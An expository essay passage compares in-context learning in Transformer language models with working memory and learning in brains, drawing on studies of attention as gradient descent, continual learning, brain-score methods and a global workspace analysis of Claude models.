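Most language models are Transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token separately. The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. From this vector, the attention layer calculates three more, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a token's query *q*<sub>j</sub> with the keys *k*<sub>i</sub> of the tokens up to that point, and adds in their values *v*<sub>i</sub> according to how well they match:

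$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i a_{ij}v_i,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q_j)}{\sum_m \exp(k_m\cdot q_j)}$$

Here *e*<sub>j</sub> is the token's vector and *P* is a matrix of weights. The formula for *a*<sub>ij</sub>, called softmax, turns the matches into fractions that add up to 1. Training sets the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, but the keys and values also depend on the text.

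When "dax" appears a second time, attention can find the first "dax" and retrieve information about the text around it. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described a circuit of this kind, which they named an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow as before. But copying doesn't explain how a model could work out a rule, such as the relation between size and price in Amodei's list of houses.

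### Attention as a step of gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that attention can fit a rule to examples in the context. Suppose the rule is *y* = *Wx* and the context contains *N* examples. Ordinary gradient descent would start from some weights *W*<sub>0</sub> and reduce the average of half the squared error:

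$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)^2$$

One step of size *η* changes the weights by

$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-W_0x_i)\,x_i^{T}$$

so the prediction for a new input *x* becomes

$$(W_0+\Delta W)x=W_0x+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-W_0x_i)(x_i\cdot x)$$

The last sum has the form of attention, where each example's input is a key, its error is the corresponding value, and the new input is the query. It differs from standard attention only in that it doesn't apply softmax to the matches. This is called linear attention, and von Oswald and colleagues worked out weights with which a single linear attention layer takes the step exactly.

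For example, suppose the context contains *x* = (1, 0) with *y* = 2, and *x* = (0, 1) with *y* = 3, and the query is (1, 1). We start from zero weights and take a step of size 2. Since there are two examples, *η*/*N* is 1. Gradient descent gives weights of 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3), which predict 2 + 3 = 5. Linear attention reaches the same answer without calculating those weights. The query's dot product with each key is 1, so the layer adds 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5. (The published construction reverses the signs of the values, so the layer produces −5 and a final multiplication by −1 gives 5.)

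The construction shows what attention can do, but not whether training would lead to it. The researchers trained a linear attention layer on random problems, each with ten examples. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones almost perfectly. The layer also made the same kind of errors as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than those in training. Byrnes had objected that engineers would have to solve the problem of learning twice, but here the outer loop found a simple version of the inner one by itself.

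### From small networks to large models

Unlike this layer, large language models use softmax and receive inputs and answers as separate tokens, and few of their tasks are linear. When von Oswald and colleagues separated the inputs from the answers, a two-layer network apparently used its first layer to join them and its second to take one step of gradient descent. A single softmax layer couldn't match gradient descent, although it came closer with two sets of queries, keys and values. The researchers expected their findings "to only explain a limited part of a complex process".

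Deeper networks also did better than plain gradient descent. Our example was easy because the two inputs were perpendicular. Suppose the second one is instead *x* = (1, 1) with *y* = 5, which fits the same weights of (2, 3). The step now gives weights of 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (1, 1) = (7, 5), which predict 12 for the second input instead of 5. A smaller step would reduce the error, but no single step in that direction reaches (2, 3).

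A second-order method corrects for the overlap between inputs. Here it multiplies (7, 5) by the inverse of the matrix Σ*x*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>, which gives (2, 3) immediately. The deeper networks behaved like gradient descent with a partial correction of this sort. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that Transformers use a second-order method instead of gradient descent. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of this research, a linear attention layer trained as well as possible takes one "preconditioned" gradient step, meaning one adjusted separately for different directions.

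The main evidence against the gradient-descent account comes from an ordinary pre-trained model. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, gave Meta's LLaMa-7B the same eight examples of a classification task in ten different orders. The order affected its predictions, whereas a gradient step on the average loss is the same in any order. Putting examples in the context also changed the model's outputs differently from fine-tuning on them (training the finished model a little further). In a model of LLaMa's size, the key and query matrices constructed to implement gradient descent would be more than 99.99% zeros, but LLaMa's real ones are much less sparse.

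These results are good evidence against an exact equivalence in large models. They leave open whether some layers do something similar for some tasks, perhaps processing the examples one at a time, in which case the order of the examples would matter.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe another equivalence, which holds for any text. Suppose attention gives a token the vector *a* without the context and *a* + *δ* with it. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a weight matrix *W*. Leaving out the context and changing the matrix by

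$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

would give the same result, because Δ*W* times *a* equals *W* times *δ*. Reading a context therefore has the same effect as a small edit to the weights. But the computer never makes this edit, and the edit is different for each token the model processes, whereas training produces one set of weights for all later inputs. The equivalence also holds for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. It is therefore weak evidence that learning from context resembles training.

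### Recognising a task or learning it

A model may do well in context because the examples help it identify a task it has already learned. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with random labels and found that this often reduced accuracy only slightly. The examples seem to have helped the models identify the kind of task rather than learn how to do it. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They argue that if pre-training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, learning from context is more about identifying the task than learning it. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, found that in their theoretical model a few examples remove most of the uncertainty about the type of task.

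Recognition can't explain every result. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that a hostile review counted as "positive". Large models tended to follow the reversed labels, while small ones kept to the usual meanings. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on linear functions. Models trained on functions that were too alike could learn only similar functions from context, but those trained on a wide enough variety could learn any linear function.

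This is surprising because, as *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, a model trained on a fixed set of tasks would get its best training score by treating every context as coming from one of them. The same study found that kernel regression, a simpler method that doesn't learn its own features, can also do linear regression in context. So at least this kind of in-context learning doesn't depend on anything specific to Transformers.

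The two explanations are compatible. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites evidence that models use different strategies under different conditions, which would explain why experiments disagree.

### How much a model can learn from a long context

A stronger test uses material that barely appears in a model's training data. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro model, when given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences, could translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit of such a book came from its translated sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. The models in their study seem to have generalised from examples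 but learned little from explanations. This gives some support to Byrnes's doubts about what a model could learn from linear algebra textbooks, though newer models may do better.

Models don't use every part of a long context equally well. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The model was right about 76% of the time when that document came first, but only 54% when it was in the middle, slightly below the 56% it scored with no documents. NoLiMa, a harder test from 2025, uses questions that share few words with the relevant sentence. For example, a text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model has to say who has been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99% on short texts and about 70% on texts of 32,000 tokens. Companies have since replaced both models, so these results may understate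 what current models can do.

Knowledge in the weights can also override the context. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) compares a model before and after fine-tuning on facts about where people live. Both versions were told that someone called Trrrrqe lives in Kjheergg and then asked where Trrrrqe lives. The original model answered correctly, but the fine-tuned one named a different city.

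The strongest argument for the working-memory comparison is that the model keeps nothing when the context ends, which *Agentic Large Language Models* calls "long-term memory loss". A person who closes the Kalamang grammar after weeks of study will still know some Kalamang. A model's context is like working memory in how long it lasts, but it holds much more. It can contain a whole grammar book, while people can hold only about four separate items in working memory at once, by a common estimate.

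### How brains hold information for a few seconds

Since the 1970s, researchers have found neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that keep firing while a monkey remembers something it can no longer see. This persistent firing is the obvious counterpart of activations that stay available while a model processes more text.

Short-lived changes at synapses may also contribute to working memory. When a neuron fires, calcium builds up in the endings of its axon, and for about a second afterwards each new pulse can release more neurotransmitter. In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo and colleagues proposed that this effect could preserve a memory while the neurons are barely firing. A weak signal to the whole region would then reactivate the neurons that had recently fired.

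Nathan Rose and colleagues found evidence for silent storage in 2016. People remembered two items but paid attention to only one. The pattern of brain activity for the other item faded until the researchers couldn't detect it, but a magnetic pulse to the head briefly brought it back. The memory might have survived in activity too faint to measure, so the experiment doesn't show that synapses held it. If they did, the brain has a form of storage between momentary activity and lasting memory, and a change at a synapse isn't always long-term learning.

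### Learning about rewards through activity

In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind showed how a network can learn new tasks through activity alone. They used a recurrent network, in which units feed back to one another so that activity carries over from one step to the next. In one task, the network repeatedly chose between two options that gave rewards with different probabilities, which changed between episodes. A reinforcement learning algorithm gradually adjusted the network's weights over many episodes, and the researchers then froze the weights. Given a new pair of options, the network still tried both and came to prefer the better one, even though its only record of the rewards from this pair was in its activity.

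The network could also learn in a way that Harry Harlow had observed in monkeys in 1949. Harlow gave the monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects. In each pair, the same object hid food for several trials. The monkeys learned the first pairs slowly, but after hundreds of pairs they usually chose correctly from the second trial on, because they could tell from the first trial which object hid the food. Jane Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex and connected regions to become a second system that learns through its activity.

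A living brain's synapses never stop changing, so it is hard to test whether an animal can learn without changes to them. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* comes close. It compared mice doing a task in which the better option sometimes switched with recurrent networks whose weights stayed fixed during sessions of 500 trials. Blocking one form of synaptic plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, impaired the mice's improvement from session to session. It didn't impair trial-to-trial learning in expert mice, but silencing the region's activity did. This is good evidence for two learning processes in one region, though other forms of plasticity or other regions could still have helped the experts.

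*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* describes rats learning a rule about how food sources run out and refill. As they learned it, activity patterns in their medial prefrontal cortex changed in a way that affected how the region learned the value of actions from later rewards.

Language models can also improve in context if the context includes their earlier attempts and scores. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) show in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* that attention can weight those attempts by reward, much as a basic reinforcement learning algorithm does. The two match exactly only under simplifying conditions.

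In all these cases, working memory is part of how the learning happens. A learner can get better at a new task by using activity to keep track of what has worked so far. Calling in-context learning "working memory" therefore describes where the information is and how long it lasts, without ruling out that the model learns from it.

### Fast and slow memory

Activity can't preserve a memory for years. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison for epilepsy removed much of his hippocampus on both sides. Afterwards Molaison could keep a number in mind by repeating it, but forgot it once something distracted him. He retained many memories from before the operation. *Nested Learning* compares deployed language models to people with this condition, called anterograde amnesia. The comparison is imperfect, because Molaison's brain could still learn some things, which a frozen model can't do. Over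 several days he got better at tracing a shape seen in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain might need both a hippocampus and a cortex. Their theory, complementary learning systems, is the basis for Gaskell's account of how people learn new words. The cortex stores knowledge in overlapping patterns, which help it generalise but expose it to catastrophic interference. The hippocampus records each event in a more separate pattern, and later replays these patterns so that the cortex can learn them gradually.

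Recordings from rats support the idea of replay. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that had fired together while rats explored tended to fire together again when the rats slept. Consolidation in the cortex can apparently be fast when new information fits what the animal already knows. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues spent weeks teaching rats where to find several flavours of food. The rats then learned the places of two new flavours in a single trial, and still remembered them after the researchers damaged the hippocampus two days later.

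*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's weights to the cortex, and its in-context learning to both the hippocampus and working memory. It likens fine-tuning to consolidation during sleep. However, the hippocampus can keep a memory after a person has stopped thinking about it, whereas a model loses anything that leaves its context. The paper's own model of a person has a separate store of text memories, which corresponds to the hippocampus, and retrieves relevant ones into a temporary workspace. This arrangement matches the brain better, since a language model without external memory has counterparts of the cortex and working memory but not of the hippocampus.

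### Systems that blur the levels

One of the older ways engineers have tried to fill that gap is with fast weights, which a network rewrites as it processes its input. Linear attention is mathematically equivalent to a network with fast weights. In our example, a program could store both examples and compare them with the query when it arrives, or it could add them up as it goes and store only the total, (2, 3). Both methods give the answer 5, but the first looks like remembering two examples and the second like learning a rule. Whether a stored number is an activation or a weight can therefore depend on how someone arranges the calculation. Standard attention, with softmax, can't be reduced to a running total in this way, so the model has to keep every key and value.

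It helps to separate two questions, whether the weights change and whether anything survives the end of the conversation:

| | Lost afterwards | Kept afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights stay the same** | Ordinary in-context learning | External notes |
| **Weights change** | Test-time training with a reset | Fine-tuning on past conversations |

In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights on the text it is currently reading. Some versions then restore the original weights, so what the model learned is lost, as it is when a context ends. External notes persist without changing the weights, but each note has to go back into the context before it has any effect. Fine-tuning on past conversations is the closest match to consolidation, since the model no longer needs the original text afterwards.

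*Nested Learning*, by researchers at Google, proposes that parts of a network update at a range of speeds instead of two. It describes a standard Transformer as having attention that updates constantly and MLPs that never update after training. Its alternative, Hope, has a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slow ones change little and keep knowledge longer. A slower block may be able to restore part of what a faster one loses. The researchers report promising results on continual learning and long texts, but the design may not work as well in a large commercial model.

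### Continual learning in late 2026

Changing the weights of a deployed model can damage abilities it already has. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey from August 2026, describes a study by Luo and colleagues in which models of 1 to 7 billion weights lost some of their knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as fine-tuning continued. The larger of these models lost more. Another study found that training on a sequence of new tasks weakened models' safety training and their ability to follow instructions.

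Some of this forgetting is less serious than it looks. According to the survey, Zheng and colleagues found that models sometimes keep the underlying knowledge but stop applying it to the task, and that freezing the lower layers largely prevents this. Mixing in old data also helps. Ibrahim and colleagues continued pre-training on new text with models of up to 10 billion weights, included a small share of the original text, and found almost no decline in performance on the original material. The survey also reports that reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on fixed examples, because the model learns from its own outputs and so stays closer to its earlier behaviour.

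Harrington and colleagues compared eight ways of updating one model, Qwen3-8B, as it moved through three unrelated tasks: using software tools, answering finance questions, and answering biology questions. Two of the methods changed only the model's instructions or notes. One of these, GEPA, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. A model can therefore forget without any change to its weights, since rewriting its instructions for a new task can remove what helped with an old one.

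The most stable method, SDFT, changed the weights but used the previous version of the model as a teacher, which discouraged large changes in its behaviour. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Neither test-time training with a reset nor a method that compresses text into a small add-on produced steady improvement.

Harrington and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without losing facts that hadn't. Methods that used an earlier version of the model as a guide had trouble on this test because they tended to also preserve outdated facts. Reinforcement learning adapted better but was sensitive to errors in the reward. A model that learns continually would need to change some knowledge quickly while protecting the rest, and none of the eight methods did this reliably.

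These experiments used a fairly small model, and companies may have better unpublished methods. Douglas's prediction that someone would solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026 could still come true, but the published research doesn't yet support it. New methods for reducing forgetting are still appearing. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), for example, describes one that restricts the directions in which training can change the weights.

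## How closely activity in networks matches activity in brains

Two learners can store knowledge differently and still respond to the world in similar ways. Since 2014, researchers have found many similarities between activity in trained networks and activity in brains. Some take these similarities as a sign that brains and networks also learn alike, an inference that holds only if other ways of learning would have led to different activity.

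### Two ways to compare activity

A network's units don't correspond one-to-one with neurons, so researchers compare them indirectly. One method is to show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal, and test how well the network's activations predict the neural recordings. Researchers use some of the data to fit a linear regression, which models each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the network's activations. They test the regression on pictures or sentences they held back. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is the basis of the "brain score".

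The other method, representational similarity analysis, compares which things each system treats as alike. Suppose a network has two units, with activations of (3, 1) for a dog, (3, 2) for a wolf and (0, 5) for a car. A brain scan measures three small patches of tissue, with responses of (1, 0, 2), (1, 2, 2) and (5, 0, 5). We can't match two units to three patches, but we can calculate how far apart the stimuli are within each system:

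| Pair | Distance in the network | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| **Dog and wolf** | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| **Dog and car** | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| **Wolf and car** | 4.2 | 5.4 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.96, because both systems respond similarly to the dog and the wolf and differently to the car. Real studies need far more than three stimuli. In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024), Ren, Jin and colleagues used this method to compare 23 language models with brain scans. They found that larger models and those with more pre-training data tended to match the scans better.

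Regression is the more lenient method because it can give a weight of zero to any unit that has no counterpart in the brain. A high score shows that the network contains the information needed to predict the brain's responses, but the network may also contain a lot of other information.

Either way, the recordings are noisy, and a brain doesn't respond in exactly the same way twice. Even a perfect model therefore has a maximum score, called the noise ceiling. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the formula for the simplest case:

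$$NC=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

Here *σ*<sub>s</sub>² is the variance of the repeatable part of the response, *σ*<sub>η</sub>² is the variance of the noise, and *n* is the number of repetitions averaged together. If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the ceiling is 0.45 for a single presentation and 0.89 for an average of 16. A correlation of 0.4 would be close to the ceiling in the first case but less than half of it in the second.

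### The founding results

Yamins, Hong and colleagues started this line of research in vision with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). They recorded from 168 sites in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects, while the animals saw 5,760 images. They tested thousands of convolutional networks on the same images. Networks that were better at naming the type of object also tended to be better at predicting the neurons' responses. The correlation was 0.78 among networks from a search that selected for object recognition and used no neural data.

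The best network predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. A hypothetical model given only the correct category of every image did worse, so category information alone doesn't explain the network's match to the brain. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* describes a later convolutional network that reached a correlation of 0.88 with the same area after correction for noise. The first network's middle layers also predicted V4, an earlier stage of the pathway.

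The 2014 correlation came mostly from a search that adjusted 57 settings, such as the number of layers, rather than from gradient descent. The search drew the weights at random within limits that it also adjusted. It was more like an outer loop than within-lifetime learning, but it still led to networks that resembled the cortex.

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison for language, using 43 models and three sets of brain recordings. The best model overall, OpenAI's GPT2-xl, came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on two sets but reached only 32% on the third, in which people listened to stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, while performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. The paper concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands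 language.

A score close to 100% still leaves most of the variance in the recordings unexplained, because the estimated ceilings were correlations of only 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. Even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variance. The ceilings may also be too low. Maier and colleagues show that the usual methods underestimate the ceiling when people's brains differ, or when one person's responses drift between sessions. The method from the 2021 study extrapolates using a curve that levels off too early, which they suggest may be why later models have scored above 100%. They recommend reporting a range when researchers know only a lower limit for the ceiling. A correlation of 0.30 with an estimated ceiling of 0.32 would then be reported as a score between 30% and 94%.

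More recent studies have looked for finer matches. Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, compared 17 language models with the brain activity of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers best matched the brain's early responses to a word, and deeper layers matched later responses, especially in larger models with more context. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) looked at regions that respond consistently to a concept however it is presented. After correction for the noise ceiling, a region's consistency correlated with how well the models predicted its activity when people read sentences (0.46) or saw clusters of related words (0.63), but hardly at all when they looked at pictures (0.02).

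### Other things that predict brain activity

Schrimpf and colleagues found that language models with random weights also scored well above chance, and took this as a sign that the architecture itself resembles the brain. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025) give a simpler explanation in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. On the data they examined, the position of words and the rate at which they appeared fully accounted for the untrained models' scores. These features were even competitive with trained models.

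The way researchers divide their data can inflate scores too. Brain scans change slowly, so neighbouring sentences in a passage produce similar scans. If researchers shuffle the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, many test sentences will have a neighbour in the training set, and a model can score well by identifying which passage a sentence came from. Keeping each passage within a single set avoids this. According to *Open reviews* (2025), the problem affects two core results of the 2021 language study. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, had already found that sentence length, sentence position and fixed word meanings could account for much of a trained model's score on one of that study's datasets.

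Despite these criticisms, the match is not entirely an artefact. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations with brain scans remained under other measures of similarity and with fewer dimensions, and that they were specific to models trained on human language. Which human language a model is trained on also matters. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) used scans of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. A model trained mainly on Chinese matched the Chinese speakers best and the English speakers worst, while an English-dominant model with a matched architecture showed the reverse, a difference that word rate alone could hardly explain.

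Another approach is to change how brain-like a model is and see what else changes. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), models trained to match brain scans less well became worse at language tasks, and models trained to match them better improved. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) added a control with altered targets. An ordinary model had a similarity score of 0.095. Training it towards any target built in the same general way, even one without the brain's content, raised the score to 0.31, and using the real brain data added only 0.028. The model did not improve on a standard grammar test. This study shows that a similarity score can triple with almost no contribution from the brain data, but it used a single set of 627 sentences, so it doesn't refute the first study.

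Different kinds of network can also get similarly high scores. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues tested how well 224 vision networks predicted human brain scans. Convolutional networks and Transformers did about equally well when other factors were the same, and what the networks had seen in training made more difference. *Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes a stricter test, in which a network that matches one brain region should also resemble each of the other regions as much as that region does. These patterns of similarity between regions are very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often fail to reproduce them, and networks with nearly equal brain scores can differ sharply.

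### Grid cells and texture

Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus that fire at locations forming a triangular lattice as an animal moves around. In 2018 two groups trained recurrent networks to track position from speed and direction, and found units with grid-like activity. These results made it seem that any system that navigates well would develop grid cells.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this in 2022 by training thousands of such networks with different design choices. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grid cells. Whether the lattice appeared depended on particular choices, especially how the researchers encoded the correct position that the network had to report. One encoding that worked used artificial place cells, each with a ring of inhibition around its preferred location. So the task alone didn't produce grid cells, and researchers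 hoping to find them had settled on designs that did. A related paper, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, describes a case in which the networks that best predicted neural recordings didn't match key properties of the brain circuit.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a broader criticism in 2022, based on behaviour. Convolutional networks that predicted activity in visual cortex well often classified objects by texture. A typical network classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, while people called it a cat. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture could predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. Bowers and colleagues wanted experiments that deliberately separate such features, instead of more scores on photographs. Some larger vision models have since come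 much closer to people in relying on shape, which weakens this example but not the argument for such experiments.

### Whether successful learners converge

One reply to these criticisms is that difficult tasks have few good solutions. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued in 2021 that the harder the task, the more alike the systems that succeed at it must be. On this view, grid cells failed to appear reliably because tracking position in a simple box is too easy to require them. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that separately trained vision and language models grow more alike as they improve, and proposed that this happens because they are all learning about the same world.

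If this is right, it explains why networks resemble brains, but it also makes the resemblance poor evidence that they learned alike. Octopus and human eyes both have a lens that focuses light on a retina, although they evolved separately. Edge detectors are a closer example. Vision networks trained on photographs reliably develop them in their first layer through gradient descent, while ferrets have cells tuned to edges before they open their eyes. Training produces similar activity in the networks to what development largely produces in ferrets, so matching activity can't show whether training is more like evolution or more like within-lifetime learning.

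It is also risky to infer a brain's objective from how well a network matches its activity. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* disputes the conclusion that the brain's language system exists to predict words. Within a language model, the layers that best predict the next word are not the ones that best match the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues had themselves found that middle layers matched the brain better than the output layer did. The alternative explanation is that predicting text leads a model to discover many features of language, and a brain needs those features whatever its objective. *Back to the Feature* similarly argues that a single score hides which features produce the match.

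Comparing several objectives on the same recordings is more informative than testing only one. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* reports that a network trained to predict upcoming visual input reproduced the properties of neurons in visual cortex better than rival models did. This favours prediction over the alternatives tested, though an untested objective might do better.

### The order in which abilities appear

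Comparing the stages of learning might reveal more about how networks and brains learn than comparing the end points. In 2023, Linnea Evanson, Yair Lakretz and Jean-Rémi King compared the order in which 48 small GPT-2 models, trained from scratch, acquired grammatical skills with the order seen in the speech of 54 children aged 18 months to six years. The models' order was consistent and partly matched the children's. But learners can share an order simply because some constructions are harder or rarer than others.

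Children and language models differ more in how they learn single words. In 2022 Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen compared how the two learn over 600 words that children typically learn early. Both were slower to learn words that tend to occur in long sentences. But the models depended far more on word frequency, and concreteness affected the two very differently, perhaps because children can also see and touch what many words refer to.

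Other studies follow a model through training but compare it with adult brains. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues tested 34 checkpoints (saved stages of training) in models of eight sizes. The match with the brain's language network rose along with formal competence, meaning knowledge of linguistic rules, and was less closely related to functional competence, such as reasoning and knowledge of the world. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found that models come to predict the left hemisphere better than the right as they acquire formal competence. These results help identify which abilities the match depends on. They don't show that children's brains pass through the same stages, since the adults had already learned language.

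Evanson and colleagues came closer in 2025, with recordings from electrodes that doctors had implanted in 46 children, teenagers and adults with epilepsy. The brains of children aged two to five already responded to speech sounds, while responses to whole words appeared in additional areas only at older ages. Representations that language models acquired through training were also detectable only in the older brains. This is the most direct evidence of a shared course of development, but the study compared different people at different ages, and older children differ from younger ones in many ways besides how much language they have heard.

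### A workspace in a language model

Two systems might also be organised alike even if their activity doesn't match. Global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems outside awareness, and that a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. A person can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude models have something that works similarly.

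The researchers looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each token, they measured how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the chance of the model producing that token, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. This gave them a direction in activation space for each token, such as "spider" or "ant". They could then swap the amounts of activity along two of these directions to replace one concept with another and see what changed.

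| Property of a workspace | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Report** | Have the model silently choose a sport, then swap soccer for rugby | It says it chose rugby |
| **Deliberate control** | Tell it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting | "Orange" appears in its activations |
| **Reasoning** | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then swap spider for ant | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
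| **Flexible use** | Make the same swap in questions about a country's capital, language and continent | In the best cases, every answer changes to fit |
| **Selectivity** | Swap Spanish for French while it reads a Spanish passage | It names the language as French but continues the passage in Spanish |

The researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's output, which partly guarantees success on the first test but not the other results. Swaps like the one with the spider succeeded 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test of flexible use succeeded in 76 of 192 attempts, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Results were especially poor for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or the method fails to find them.

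The workspace was small, with about 25 directions active at a time, and these accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. When the researchers suppressed the most active directions, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero under the strongest suppression. With these directions suppressed, it did better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working.

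The researchers also tested for what the theory calls ignition, a sudden commitment to one interpretation. They gave the model a blend of two countries' names. In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations moved sharply towards one country or the other.

Gurnee and colleagues did not record brain activity. Their claim is about what parts of the model do, so a high or low brain score would neither confirm nor refute it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's developers, describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, during which the research changed partly in response to their questions. The paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences, and it acknowledges that the likeness to the brain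 is incomplete. In the theory, information spreads through loops that carry signals back and forth between brain regions, whereas a language model passes information through its layers once for each token. The paper also found no clear counterpart in the model to the brain's separate specialised systems.

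## How much data and computation each learner uses

Networks seem to need far more experience than brains, even when they end up responding in much the same way. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, cite an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, put the total by age five at about 50 million, more than the 35 million that the top of that range would give.

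Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. At three-quarters of a word per token, Llama 3's text comes to about 11 trillion words. The ratio between this and a person's data depends on which correspondence one chooses:

| If this is the match | Human data | Model data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-training and childhood** | 50 million words by age five | 11 trillion words | 225,000 |
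| **Pre-training and evolution** | 730 billion words heard by a line of ancestors | 11 trillion words | 15 |
| **Reading a prompt and hearing a new word** | A few sentences about "dax" | The same few sentences | 1 |

The second row uses Grimmer's estimate for 100,000 years, which makes the comparison too favorable to the model, because those words could affect the genome only indirectly. In Amodei's view, pre-training serves some of the functions of both evolution and childhood. Counting both would add 50 million words to 730 billion, which hardly changes the ratio.

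Even the first row doesn't show how much text a model needs to match a five-year-old. Companies keep adding text because it continues to improve their models, and that text covers many languages, programming and law. Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put the gap between models and children at three or four orders of magnitude. The ratio here is larger because companies now use more text, not because models have become worse at learning.

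### What a word count leaves out

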